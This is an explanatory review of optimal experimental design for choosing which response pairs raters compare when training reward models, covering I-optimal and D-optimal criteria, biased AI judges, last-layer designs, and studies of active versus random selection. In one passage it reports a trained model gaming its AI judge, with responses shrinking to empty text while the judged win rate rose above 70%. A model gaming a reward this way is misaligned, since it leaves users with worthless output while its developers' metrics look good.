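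A mixed logit model with three ingredients has five average coefficients and up to 15 variances and covariances. With ten ingredients, it has 54 average coefficients and up to 1,485 variances and covariances, so a planner would have to assume that most of the variances and covariances are zero. The probit model can have fewer parameters. For example, letting the noise grow with the distance between two blends adds only one.

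Pairwise labels also reveal little about groups of raters. A 55% win rate might mean that every rater slightly prefers one response, or that raters split 60-40 with stronger, opposite preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify an unknown distribution of tastes, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A model with only a few groups is easier to identify, provided each rater labels several pairs and the developer records who labelled what.

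*PEBS* is a less demanding compromise. It adjusts for how each rater uses the rating scale, but pulls the adjustment towards the average when that rater has given few labels. This corrects differences in calibration but does not identify groups with different values.

The planner also has to think about varied tastes before collecting the data. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) notes that they can change a design's efficiency substantially, so the design has to take them into account. Its formula for the minimum sample size is

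N ≥ t² × (variance per respondent) / β²,

where β is here the coefficient of interest and t is the required ratio of the coefficient to its standard error. If noise or conflicting tastes halve the apparent coefficient, the planner needs four times as many respondents.

Even with a perfect model of varied tastes, the developer would have to decide what the reward should represent. Liu and colleagues ask whether it should be average utility, the utility of a particular group, each user's own utility, or some compromise that treats no group too badly. The moment matrix specifies which responses need accurate predictions, but the developer must also decide whose utility those predictions should represent.

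### AI judges with biases of their own

Developers who can't afford enough human labels often add labels from AI judges, whose preferences differ systematically from people's. They usually calibrate the judge by checking its labels against human ones on a reference dataset. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing informative pairs can undo this calibration.

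Suppose a judge favours longer responses, raising their chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The longer response is more accurate in half of the reference pairs and less accurate in the other half. The judge overrates accuracy in the first half and underrates it in the second, so the errors cancel. If a design picks 80% of its pairs from the first half, the same judge will choose the more accurate response 6 percentage points too often on average, and the reward model will overestimate how much people care about accuracy.

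Du and colleagues therefore estimate the judge's bias together with the human reward. Human labels follow the logit model with a utility difference of θ'd. For the judge's labels, they add a'w to this difference, where w describes features of the pair that trigger the bias and a measures its strength. A judge's label depends on both θ and a, so if length and accuracy always vary together in the selected pairs, no number of judge labels can separate a preference for accuracy from a bias towards length.

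The information about human preferences that remains is

A − CD⁻¹C',

where A is the apparent information about θ, D is the information about the bias, and C measures their overlap. Human labels add to A without adding to the overlap. If there is only one reward coefficient and its squared correlation with the bias is 0.96, just 4% of the apparent information is left. The design minimises the policy-weighted prediction variance, as in the earlier criterion, but calculates it from this reduced information. The algorithm first gives every candidate pair a fractional weight, then keeps the pairs with the largest weights and swaps pairs while that improves the criterion. Du and colleagues prove that, in large samples and if the bias model is right, the criterion gives the lowest policy loss that any estimator can guarantee near the true parameters, and they construct an estimator that achieves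 it.

In a simulation, the policy loss was about 40 times as high without a bias model as with the correct one. A bias model so flexible that it could imitate any effect of the reward made the judge's labels useless and raised the loss almost sixfold.

The main test used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, along with archived labels from 17 AI judges. The researchers tried 15 combinations of 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 judge labels, each on 15 random splits of the data. They used a reward fitted to a separate, larger set of human labels to measure policy regret, the loss from training on the estimated reward.

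| How the judge's pairs were chosen | Mean policy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No judge labels | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Policy-weighted, without the discount for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Policy-weighted, with the discount for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The new design's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the policy-weighted design without the discount. This comparison is the fairest test of the discount because the two designs used the same weights, budgets and final estimator. The new design's regret was also 18.9% lower than the D-optimal design's. Policy weighting without the discount did worse than D-optimality, so in this test the weights helped only when the design also allowed for the judge's bias.

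The designs hardly differed in how well they predicted which response people would choose, and even random pairs came within 0.05 percentage points of the best. I-optimality's advantage over D-optimality also disappeared with the largest budgets. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human ones, D-optimal designs did slightly better on average, though the difference could easily be chance.

The gains were largest for judges whose bias was hard to tell apart from human preferences, such as the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. There was no gain for the 70-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions. Both models are old, and a developer with a better judge might gain little from the discount.

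The method also needs many earlier comparisons. To learn each judge's bias, Du and colleagues used 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels, which they did not count in the budgets. At $1.30 each, the human labels would cost about $11,000. In a simulation with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, the discount hurt when the bias model came from only 240 or 480 earlier comparisons, made no clear difference with 960, and helped with 1,920.

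A planner could use the same calculation in an I-optimal mixture design by keeping the moment matrix for the simplex and replacing M with the reduced information. The biased judge could also be a group of crowdworkers who supply most of the labels, while experts supply a smaller trusted set. The calculation would then discount any information that can't be separated from the crowdworkers' bias. Learning that bias would require comparisons labelled by both groups, as in MultiPref.

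## What changes when the reward model learns its own features?

The calculations so far assume that each response has a fixed list of features and that only the weights raters give them are unknown. In a mixture experiment, the recipe supplies the features. A neural reward model learns both its features and their weights from the comparisons, so each design relies on features that the next round of training will change. The usual remedy is to apply the information formula only to the network's last layer and repeat the calculation after each batch of labels.

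### Where the variance formula fails

A design that is optimal for the network's current features can prevent it from learning better ones, as the two-ingredient example shows. Suppose the network has learned only one feature, the proportion x of ingredient A. If raters are nearly indifferent, the best design for this feature compares pure A with pure B every time, because that pair has the largest difference in x. But the feature that measures the benefit of blending, x(1 − x), is zero for both pure ingredients, so these comparisons give the network no data from which to learn it.

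A large network also has too many weights for the formula. The last layer alone has 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and each comparison provides information about only one direction. After 500 comparisons, at least 3,596 directions are still unmeasured, so the information matrix M has no inverse. Covering every direction would take at least 4,096 labeled comparisons, or about $5,300 at $1.30 each, without counting the weights in earlier layers.

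Replacing the inverse with a pseudoinverse makes the calculation possible but can favour bad designs. Suppose two features vary equally among the responses of interest, raters are nearly indifferent, and the planner has ten labels. Each label can go to a pair that differs by 1 in either the first feature or the second. The table shows the average prediction variance under two versions of the criterion.

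| Design | With a pseudoinverse | With a regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels on the first feature | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Five labels on each feature | 1.60 | 0.89 |

The pseudoinverse assigns zero error to the unmeasured feature, so the lopsided design appears four times better than the even split. The regulariser adds the identity matrix to M, which gives each weight a prior variance of 1. An unmeasured feature then keeps that full variance, and the even split scores better.

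Shoham and Avron (2020), in *Experimental Design for Overparameterized Learning*, explain why bias matters as well as variance. They study V-optimality, another name for I-optimality, in linear regression with more weights than labels. The labels leave some directions unmeasured, and the fitting method usually keeps the weights in those directions at zero, which causes bias. This bias shrinks as labels cover more directions, unlike the bias from a fixed polynomial of the wrong shape. In their example with 100 weights, the error from randomly chosen data first falls, then rises steeply as the number of labels approaches 100, and then falls again. Bias dominates when labels are scarce, and variance dominates near the peak. With far fewer labels than weights, designs aimed mainly at reducing bias performed better in their experiments.

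A logit model can also become overconfident when it has more weights than labels. Some set of weights then usually predicts every observed choice, and making those weights larger always makes the choices more probable. Unless the developer penalises large weights or stops training early, the predicted chances drift towards 0 and 1. If the fitted utility difference for a pair grows from 2 to 8, its factor p(1 − p) falls about 300-fold, which can make a useful comparison look worthless.

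Even when M has an inverse, the formula ignores how developers train the network. It approximates the variance of maximum-likelihood weights on fixed features, so it leaves out early stopping and any errors in the features themselves. Du and colleagues worked out the cost of such errors in their study of biased AI judges. If a model learns its representation from m earlier comparisons and then estimates its weights from n new labels, the average policy loss is approximately

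Φ/n + C/m.

The design criterion minimises only Φ. In one of Du and colleagues' simulated examples, Φ is 50/49 and C is 25/98. When m is a quarter of n, the two terms in the loss are equal, so the true loss is twice what the criterion predicts. When m is four times n, the term containing C adds only 6%. Because C also depends on the design, a design with a lower Φ can still have a higher loss. Du and colleagues learned a description of the judge's bias in advance, but errors in a reward model's own features should add a similar term.

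### Designing comparisons for the last layer

Shen and colleagues treat everything before the last layer as a fixed way of computing features. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that stays the same throughout. A small network with three hidden layers of 64 units then converts the embedding into a score. The last layer is a weighted sum of 64 features, so the logit model applies to it directly, and a candidate pair contributes

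p̂(1 − p̂)dd',

where d is the difference in those 64 features and p̂ is the current model's predicted chance that the first response wins. After choosing a batch and obtaining its labels, they retrain all the layers of the small network on every label so far. The next batch uses the new features and predictions.

They compared eight selection rules.

| Rule | Pairs it selects |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | The batch whose information matrix has the largest determinant |
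| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, but with the information from earlier batches included |
| Entropy | Pairs with a predicted chance closest to 50% |
| Maximum difference | Pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward |
| Design matrix | The batch with the largest determinant when p̂(1 − p̂) is left out |
| Coreset | A small set that should give nearly the same fit as the whole pool |
| BatchBALD | The batch whose labels should reveal most about the parameters of a Bayesian network |
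| Random | Any pairs |

The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The embeddings and responses came from Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and from Llama 3 with 8 billion. In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which makes 22,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt. They used the rules to choose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 of these. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters. The researchers tested each trained model on 2,000 other prompts with 500 responses each, measuring how closely its ranking of each prompt's responses matched the true one and how good its top choice was.

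The two D-optimal rules did best overall on both datasets and with all three language models, and their results varied least across five repetitions. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the number of hidden units made little difference. The paper plots learning curves but has no table of scores, so the Chatbot Arena experiment of Du and colleagues gives a clearer idea of the size of the advantage. Choosing pairs by the D-optimal rule led to half the policy regret of choosing them at random, and the past-aware version did about equally well. But Du and colleagues had reduced frozen embeddings to two reward features per judge, so neither changing features nor a singular matrix was a problem.

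The D-optimal rules also worked better with smaller batches, which require more frequent retraining. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes, so the labelling schedule limits how often it can be retrained more than computing time does. A developer who buys 10,000 labels in six weekly batches gets about 1,700 at a time, more than the largest batch that Shen and colleagues tried.

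Their other main experiment allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This increased the number of possible pairs among the 5,000 responses in a round from 22,500 to about 12.5 million, although the rules again chose from a random 20,000. Learning became more efficient in most cases under every rule, and the entropy rule improved most. The test still measured rankings of responses to the same prompt, so the gain was relevant to training a policy.

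It is less clear that human raters could supply such labels. A reward model can score an answer about leftover rice and a poem about rain on the same scale, but a person may have no stable opinion about which is better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons make sense only if a single scale covers all prompts. Part of the information in each label is also about how one prompt's responses compare overall with another's, which doesn't affect the best policy.

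### Why they chose D-optimality

Shen and colleagues say they use D-optimality because it avoids inverting the information matrix and doesn't require a list of responses whose scores the model should predict well.

The first reason carries little weight here. A laptop can invert a 64-by-64 matrix in well under a millisecond. Their search also needs essentially the same calculation. Finding the best batch exactly would mean checking an enormous number of combinations, so they give every candidate pair a weight and calculate how fast the determinant changes as that weight changes. For an invertible M, this ranks the pairs by

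p̂(1 − p̂)d'M⁻¹d,

with M calculated from the whole pool. The corresponding score for I-optimality is

p̂(1 − p̂)d'M⁻¹WM⁻¹d,

where W is the moment matrix. This is the left side of the earlier test for whether a design is optimal, and it takes only one more matrix multiplication.

The second reason is more substantial, because a planner must decide which responses matter before computing W. But choosing D-optimality is also a decision about what matters, since it gives every direction in the feature space equal importance, even those in which responses rarely differ.

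Suppose a reward model has one feature for practical detail and another for whether a response contains an apology. Raters have already judged 200 near ties that differ by 1 in detail and 40 in which only one response contains an apology, so the information is 50 for the detail weight and 10 for the apology weight. Across the responses the developer expects, detail has a variance of 1, while the apology feature has a variance of about 0.01 because one response in a hundred contains an apology. The next label could go to either kind of pair.

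| Next comparison | D-optimal score | I-optimal score |
|---|---|---|
| Differs in detail | 0.005 | 0.000100 |
| Differs in the apology | 0.025 | 0.000025 |

The D-optimal rule picks the apology pair because the apology weight is less certain, while the I-optimal rule picks the detail pair because errors in the detail weight affect many more predictions. The I-optimal choice could be a mistake if training might push the policy towards apologies, as in the earlier example of a reward model that overrated them. If the planner adds apologetic responses until they make up a tenth of the target list, the variance of the apology feature rises to 0.09 and the I-optimal rule also picks the apology pair.

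### Building the I-optimal version

An I-optimal design for a neural reward model can follow the same loop as Shen and colleagues use, with a list of target responses in place of the simplex:

1. Draw several hundred prompts and have the current policy write several responses to each. Add some unusual responses as protection against exploitation.
2. Compute the last-layer features of these target responses. Within each prompt, subtract the average from every response's features, then average the products ff' over all the responses. The result is W. Subtracting the prompt's average removes its arbitrary constant, as centring did on the simplex.
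3. Start with M = μI, where μ is a positive number, and add p̂(1 − p̂)dd' for every pair that raters have already labelled.
4. For each unlabelled candidate pair, calculate how much one label would reduce tr(M⁻¹W). With v = p̂(1 − p̂), the reduction is exactly v·d'M⁻¹WM⁻¹d / (1 + v·d'M⁻¹d). Put the best pair in the batch, update M, and repeat until the batch is full.
5. Have raters label the batch, retrain the reward model on all the labels, and return to step 1.

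Updating M after every choice keeps the batch from filling with near-identical pairs, since a second copy of a pair reduces the variance less than the first. The simplest version of Shen and colleagues' search lacks this protection because it ranks all the pairs once and takes the highest-ranked ones.

The regulariser μ is the reciprocal of the prior variance of each weight. The right value depends on the scale of the features, which can change whenever the network retrains. If all the features double, weights half as large produce the same utilities, so μ has to be four times as large to represent the same belief. A planner can avoid this problem by rescaling the features to a fixed variance in each round. The planner also needs to recalculate the information from old labels with the new features, because adding new terms to the old matrix would mix two sets of coordinates.

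*Gone Fishing* (Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) developed nearly this method for classification and regression, under the name BAIT. Its targets are the whole pool of unlabelled examples. BAIT also improves the batch search by selecting twice as many examples as it needs and then removing the least useful half. In tests on images and tabular data, with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000, it matched or beat all four alternatives, including random selection.

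One of their simulations shows when the moment matrix matters. It compared BAIT with a rule that maximises the determinant, using a linear regression with 100 features. The two performed almost identically when every example contained some of each feature, because any example then gave information about all of them. BAIT did much better when each example contained only one feature and some features were far more common than others, because the determinant rule divided its labels equally among the features, while the best plan gives more labels to the common ones.

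In that simulation, the frequency of feature i was proportional to 1/i². The best number of labels for feature i is therefore proportional to 1/i, by the square-root rule from the earlier example of common and rare responses. With many labels and a negligible regulariser, splitting the labels equally gives an average variance about six times as high as this allocation does.

Learned features seem to narrow the gap between selection methods. When Ash and colleagues selected handwritten digits using features from a trained network, the methods differed only modestly. With random combinations of pixels as features, BAIT did far better than the others, but it lost that advantage when the researchers left out the moment matrix. Training tends to enlarge the features that matter for the task, so a rule that selects for large differences may pick many of the right examples without a moment matrix.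 This might also help explain why D-optimality did so well for Shen and colleagues.

### Transductive design and predictive information gain

The idea of averaging over a pool predates BAIT. Yu, Bi and Tresp (2006), in *Active Learning via Transductive Experimental Design*, minimise the average prediction variance over a known set of cases in regularised linear regression. "Transductive" means that the goal is to predict those particular cases well. They prove that their criterion selects the examples whose weighted sums, with a penalty on large weights, best reconstruct the features of all the cases. It therefore favours examples that represent many others over isolated ones.

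One experiment tested transductive design on preferences. It used film ratings from 5,000 people to choose 5 to 50 films for a questionnaire, then predicted how another 5,000 people would rate other films. Transductive design beat random questionnaires but only matched A-optimality, which ignores what the model will have to predict. Its advantage was much larger on newsgroup posts, where the documents form clear clusters. With ten labelled documents, transductive design reached an AUC of 90.2%, compared with 77.0% for random selection, and A-optimality did worse than random. Averaging over a pool seems most useful when the pool has a structure that the other criteria ignore.

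Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) applies the same idea to models without a simple variance formula. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) define it as the expected information a candidate's label gives about the label of a randomly drawn target. *BatchBALD* and similar rules instead measure the information a label gives about the model's parameters. The researchers give an extreme case in which information about the parameters grows without limit while information about the predictions of interest falls to zero. According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), MacKay introduced the underlying quantity in 1992 as the mean marginal information gain.

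EPIG is closely related to I-optimality. When the remaining uncertainty is small, a short calculation for the logit model gives

EPIG ≈ ½ p(1 − p)d'M⁻¹W\*M⁻¹d,

where W\* is the average of p\*(1 − p\*)d\*d\*' over the target pairs, which the asterisks mark. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the I-optimal score with a different moment matrix. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, show more generally that BAIT approximates predictive information gain through the last layer, while the log-determinant of the information matrix approximates the information gained about the parameters.

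The factor p\*(1 − p\*) gives a target pair with a utility difference of 5 about 1/38 the weight of a tie, because raters' choices on that pair are already predictable. But a policy trained on the reward model depends on the size of reward differences, so a developer who plans to train one should leave the factor out of the moment matrix and keep it only in M.

In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, EPIG helped most when the pool contained many irrelevant examples. In one test, the model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG outperformed the parameter-based rule by a wide margin there, and by a smaller one when the pool matched the task. It still did well when the researchers drew the targets from the pool itself. They also note that the targets can be examples nobody is able to label. A developer could aim for accurate scores on responses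 to private user requests while showing raters only public ones.

Nobody seems to have tried EPIG itself on human comparisons of AI responses. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) chooses queries by what they reveal about the reward model's parameters. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies predictive information gain to tabular data. Its model stays frozen and takes the labelled examples as part of its input, so the method can add each possible label to the input and measure how the predictions for the targets change. A reward model of this kind would not need retraining after every batch. The closest methods applied to preferences are the trace criteria of Han and colleagues and Du and colleagues, which both use a frozen or reduced set of features.

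### What retraining in rounds repairs

How much retraining helps depends on what the planner doesn't know. In linear regression with fixed features, retraining doesn't change the design, because the labels don't affect which comparisons are best. In a logit model with fixed features, the planner needs a reasonable estimate of p. According to Ash and colleagues, Chaudhuri and others proved in 2015 that two rounds are nearly enough if the planner labels a random batch, fits the model, and then chooses everything else with the trace criterion. No comparable guarantee covers a network whose features change, so BAIT recalculates its information matrices in every round.

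Retraining replaces outdated features and predictions. Old labels remain useful because the new network can compute new features for the same pairs. Each batch also adds directions to the information matrix, so the regulariser gradually matters less. If the developer generates new target responses in each round, W reflects the current policy.

The first batch has to be chosen differently because there are no trained features yet. Ash and colleagues start by labeling 100 randomly chosen examples, while Han and colleagues use the starting model's own representation. With very few labels, the variance formula is unreliable whichever features the planner uses. Kirsch and Gal point out that its Gaussian approximation to the uncertainty works only once the data have narrowed down the weights, which a few labels are unlikely to do.

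Repeated training does not remove the network's inability to distinguish some responses. Suppose the last layer gives the same features to a correct answer and to one with a subtle factual error. Then d is zero, and the pair has no value under either the D-optimal or the I-optimal rule. Raters might choose the correct answer 90% of the time, but they never see the pair, so the next network gets no training data from it. The entropy rule could select this pair, since the model predicts a tie, but it would also select many pairs that really are ties.

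The criterion also doesn't prioritize labels that would improve the features. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) describes the same weakness in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between inputs. Their hyperparameters determine which inputs count as similar, much as a network's features do. Integrated prediction variance and EPIG both select data that reduce uncertainty about the targets, but neither accounts for how much the data would improve the hyperparameters.

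Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on informative embeddings, and suggest that it works because modern embeddings already make the reward nearly linear. Kirsch and Gal likewise expect last-layer methods to be most useful with large pretrained models that need only light fine-tuning. When developers fine-tune the whole reward model, a planner could save compute by choosing pairs with a small network on frozen embeddings and then training the large model on the labels. But the large model will learn different features, and the design may not suit them.

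The randomly chosen comparisons that guard against a wrong utility formula can also reveal differences between responses that the current features miss. If raters agree on which of two responses is better but the features can't distinguish them, the network hasn't yet learned something that matters to raters. The planner can also calculate d from the original embedding for some pairs, since two responses with the same last-layer features usually still differ there. With thousands of embedding dimensions and a few hundred labels, that calculation depends heavily on the regulariser, so it is better for finding varied pairs than for predicting how much error will remain.

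## Do designed comparisons beat random ones in practice?

A planner who doesn't want to compute a design can show raters random pairs of responses. Several experiments described so far favour careful selection, including those on Shen and colleagues' D-optimal rules, those on Han and colleagues' policy-weighted designs, and the simulations with pretraining data. But a recent study that compared active selection directly with random pairs in language model training found no consistent benefit.

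### Random pairs in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, in which the model in training keeps writing new responses, a judge picks the better one in each selected pair, and DPO updates the model. The experiments trained four open models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were harmlessness and helpfulness, with Anthropic's HH data, and general instruction following, with UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and AI-rated responses. Each task used 10,000 examples. AI judges supplied all the labels. They included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one specialised in safety (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5.

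The random method drew pairs uniformly from the current model's responses. The active method first kept the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, then chose the pairs whose responses differed most in the reward implied by DPO. Both methods had the same number of labels.

The table shows the number of combinations of model and judge in which each method had the higher average win rate against the model before DPO. Each average covers three runs.

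| Task | Combinations | Random higher | Active higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Instruction following | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Many of the gaps between random and active selection are small compared with the variation between runs. With the largest model and the full version of GPT-5 as judge, though, the win rate against the starting model was 54.7% after training on random pairs and 49.0% after active selection, so active selection produced no improvement.

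Active selection did help one weaker model keep its general abilities. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its average score on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with Beaver as judge and by 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. Results varied widely between runs, and some runs collapsed. In one example with Beaver as judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while the judged win rate rose above 70%.

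This protection was unreliable. On instruction following with Skywork as judge, Gemma lost more than nine points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs.

One cycle of selecting pairs and training on them also took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random selection (181 seconds versus 9).

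These results count against one selection rule, not optimal design in general. The rule doesn't use an information matrix, so nothing stops it from choosing many similar pairs. It also favours pairs whose winner the model already predicts confidently, which an I-optimal design would mostly avoid because p(1 − p) is small for them. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters and no human raters. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that other rules and much larger models might behave differently.

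### ActiveDPO and Dope

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use a rule that is closer to optimal design. They take the gradient of each response's implied reward as its features and choose the pair with the largest value of

d'V⁻¹d,

where V is the sum of dd' over the pairs chosen so far. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + d'V⁻¹d, so the rule builds a D-optimal design one pair at a time, though without the factor p(1 − p).

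The researchers tested ActiveDPO by training Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts and answer questions. In each round, they generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and labelled 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. They compared ActiveDPO with random selection, with a method that assumes a linear reward, and with the earlier active rule that Oh and colleagues later adapted. ActiveDPO's policies generally earned the highest average reward on 100 test prompts. However, the same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the policies.

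The rule that Oh and colleagues adapted performed well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama 2. Lin and colleagues suggest that pairs with a large predicted difference stop being useful once predictions are accurate. This may also help explain the later negative result. They expect selection methods to perform similarly when the data are very noisy or the model is larger.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dope, the D-optimal method that Han and colleagues compared with their own. The paper extended D-optimal design from single options to lists of answers that a person ranks. The table shows how many rankings Dope needed to match the lowest error of its closest competitors, averaged over 100 runs.

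| Data | Answers per question | Closest competitors | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions | 4 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar, a set of AI answers | 5 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic's HH data | 2 | 1,000 | 300 |

On the HH data, the design needed about 70% fewer labels than uniform random selection, which was among its closest competitors. The test favoured the design because Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the raters with a linear choice model fitted to the real labels, so the raters followed the assumed formula exactly. They measured how well the fitted model ranked answers and did not train a language model on the result.

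### Larger experiments with AI raters

The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response would win in each possible pair, and the algorithm chose the pair on which their predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels by standard RLHF.

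Only part of that tenfold saving comes from the choice of pairs. The standard method collected every label on responses from the starting model, while the new algorithm updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. Asghari and colleagues also ran this online algorithm with random pairs. It did much better than the standard method, and choosing the pairs improved it further. Their projection of a thousandfold saving at a million labels extrapolates the fitted curves well beyond the data. The rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and its simulated choices followed the logit model exactly.

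*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs from the responses of 30 open models. An AI judge labelled the pairs, and the researchers used each resulting dataset to train a reward model and, with DPO, an 8-billion-parameter policy. The table shows some of the improvements over the starting model, with the policy score averaged over four benchmarks.

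| Method | Pair it selects | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
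| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model and one from a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, InfoMax produced a reward model as good as random selection's but a worse policy. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection on both. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000.

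The success of pairs with large gaps is surprising, because the logit model implies that a nearly certain choice provides little information. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that such pairs give DPO a clearer signal than comparisons between two good answers. But Oh and colleagues also chose large gaps and gained nothing. The source of the responses may explain the different results. Thirty models of different sizes produce answers that really differ in quality. In Oh and colleagues' study, a single model wrote both responses, so a large difference in implied reward may often have been an error.

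Double Thompson sampling also has a mixed record. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found that it reached high performance with far fewer queries, but they updated only the reward model, not the language model. In the later comparison, it did worse than random selection for both models.

### A test with human raters

In all these experiments, AI models or fitted formulas supplied the new labels. A study that also used human annotators had less encouraging results, though it was on a different task.

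*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares four selection rules for detecting hate speech on TikTok, with labels from both people and language models. None reliably beat random sampling with either kind of label, though choosing the cases with the most uncertain predictions usually had a slight advantage. Active selection reduced the cost of human labelling, but not below the cost of using language models at scale. Labelling a comment as hateful differs from comparing two answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about reward models.

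Simulated raters don't get tired, take shortcuts or find some pairs confusing. A design can therefore look better in a simulation than it would with people, particularly if its comparisons are harder than random ones.

### Why the results conflict

Random selection is hardest to beat when the pool of responses already resembles the responses the model will be judged on. If raters are nearly indifferent, labelling N random pairs gives the predicted utility differences in that pool an average variance of 4r/N, where r is the number of coefficients. A D-optimal design guarantees that even the worst pair's variance is no higher than 4r/N, so random selection matches that bound on average.

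Mukherjee and colleagues give an example in which random selection fails because only one question reveals the value of a certain feature. A similar case shows how much the result depends on the measure of success. Suppose one pair of responses in 400 differs in whether a safety warning is present, and the rest differ in how detailed the responses are. Each difference is one unit, and the planner can collect 1,000 labels.

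| Selection | Labels about the warning | Variance for the warning | Average variance over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 on average | 1.6 | 0.0080 |
| D-optimal | 500 | 0.008 | 0.0080 |
| I-optimal for this pool | 48 | 0.084 | 0.0044 |

The D-optimal design would beat random selection by a factor of 200 in a test of the worst prediction, but would only match it in a test of the average prediction. The I-optimal design reduces the average variance by 45%. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, all three methods would divide the labels equally, so none would have an advantage.

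Pools can also contain many redundant pairs. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment, and two of the responses are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A label on that pair would reveal almost nothing about content. Their algorithm instead chose "positive" and "Neutral", which give different answers. Random selection wastes more labels when many responses to a prompt are nearly the same.

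The benefit of a design also depends on the number of labels. A design that always halves the variance would help a lot when predictions are poor, but hardly at all once they are accurate enough to rank most responses. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) pair responses adaptively, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and found that their method's advantage was clearest when labels were scarce. By contrast, the advantage of Asghari and colleagues' method over standard RLHF grew with the number of labels, probably because their policy kept producing better responses to compare.

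Small experiments can be hard to interpret. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on 1,400 labels from an AI annotator. The best setting of their method reached 59.7% accuracy, against 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. However, these came from a single run, and the random method's accuracy had fallen despite the extra data. They did not test the final policy.

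Noisy labels make differences between designed and random comparisons harder to detect. When labels are noisy, as in Anthropic's early helpfulness data, a design can gain little except by choosing pairs of responses whose features differ in more useful ways.

Oh and colleagues suggest that their result is due to strong base models, which need little steering and already produce responses that make good training pairs. This may be partly right, but Asghari and colleagues' Gemma model was slightly larger than any model Oh and colleagues tested and still benefited from selection. The two studies also differed in their selection rule and in whether they used a separate reward model.

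Finally, accuracy in predicting new choices can be a poor guide to the quality of the final policy. DeltaQwen produced the best policy in the table above and by far the worst reward model. Du and colleagues' designs barely improved the prediction of choices but greatly reduced policy regret, the opposite of InfoMax's pattern. A high win rate also means little if the judge is easy to exploit, as the empty responses from Gemma show.

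### When does a design pay for itself?

A design is worthwhile if the labels it saves cost more than the extra work. Let N be the number of labels that random selection would need, s the share that the design saves, c the price of a label and F the extra cost of the design. The design pays for itself when

s × N × c > F.

The amounts below are illustrative, for a project that plans one batch of comparisons.

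| Extra cost | Illustrative amount |
|---|---|
| Generating and measuring 20,000 more responses at 1.5 cents each | $300 |
| Computing the design, including 20 hours of staff time | $2,200 |
| Writing 100 unusual responses at $10 each | $1,000 |
| One week's delay | $2,500 |
| Total | $6,000 |

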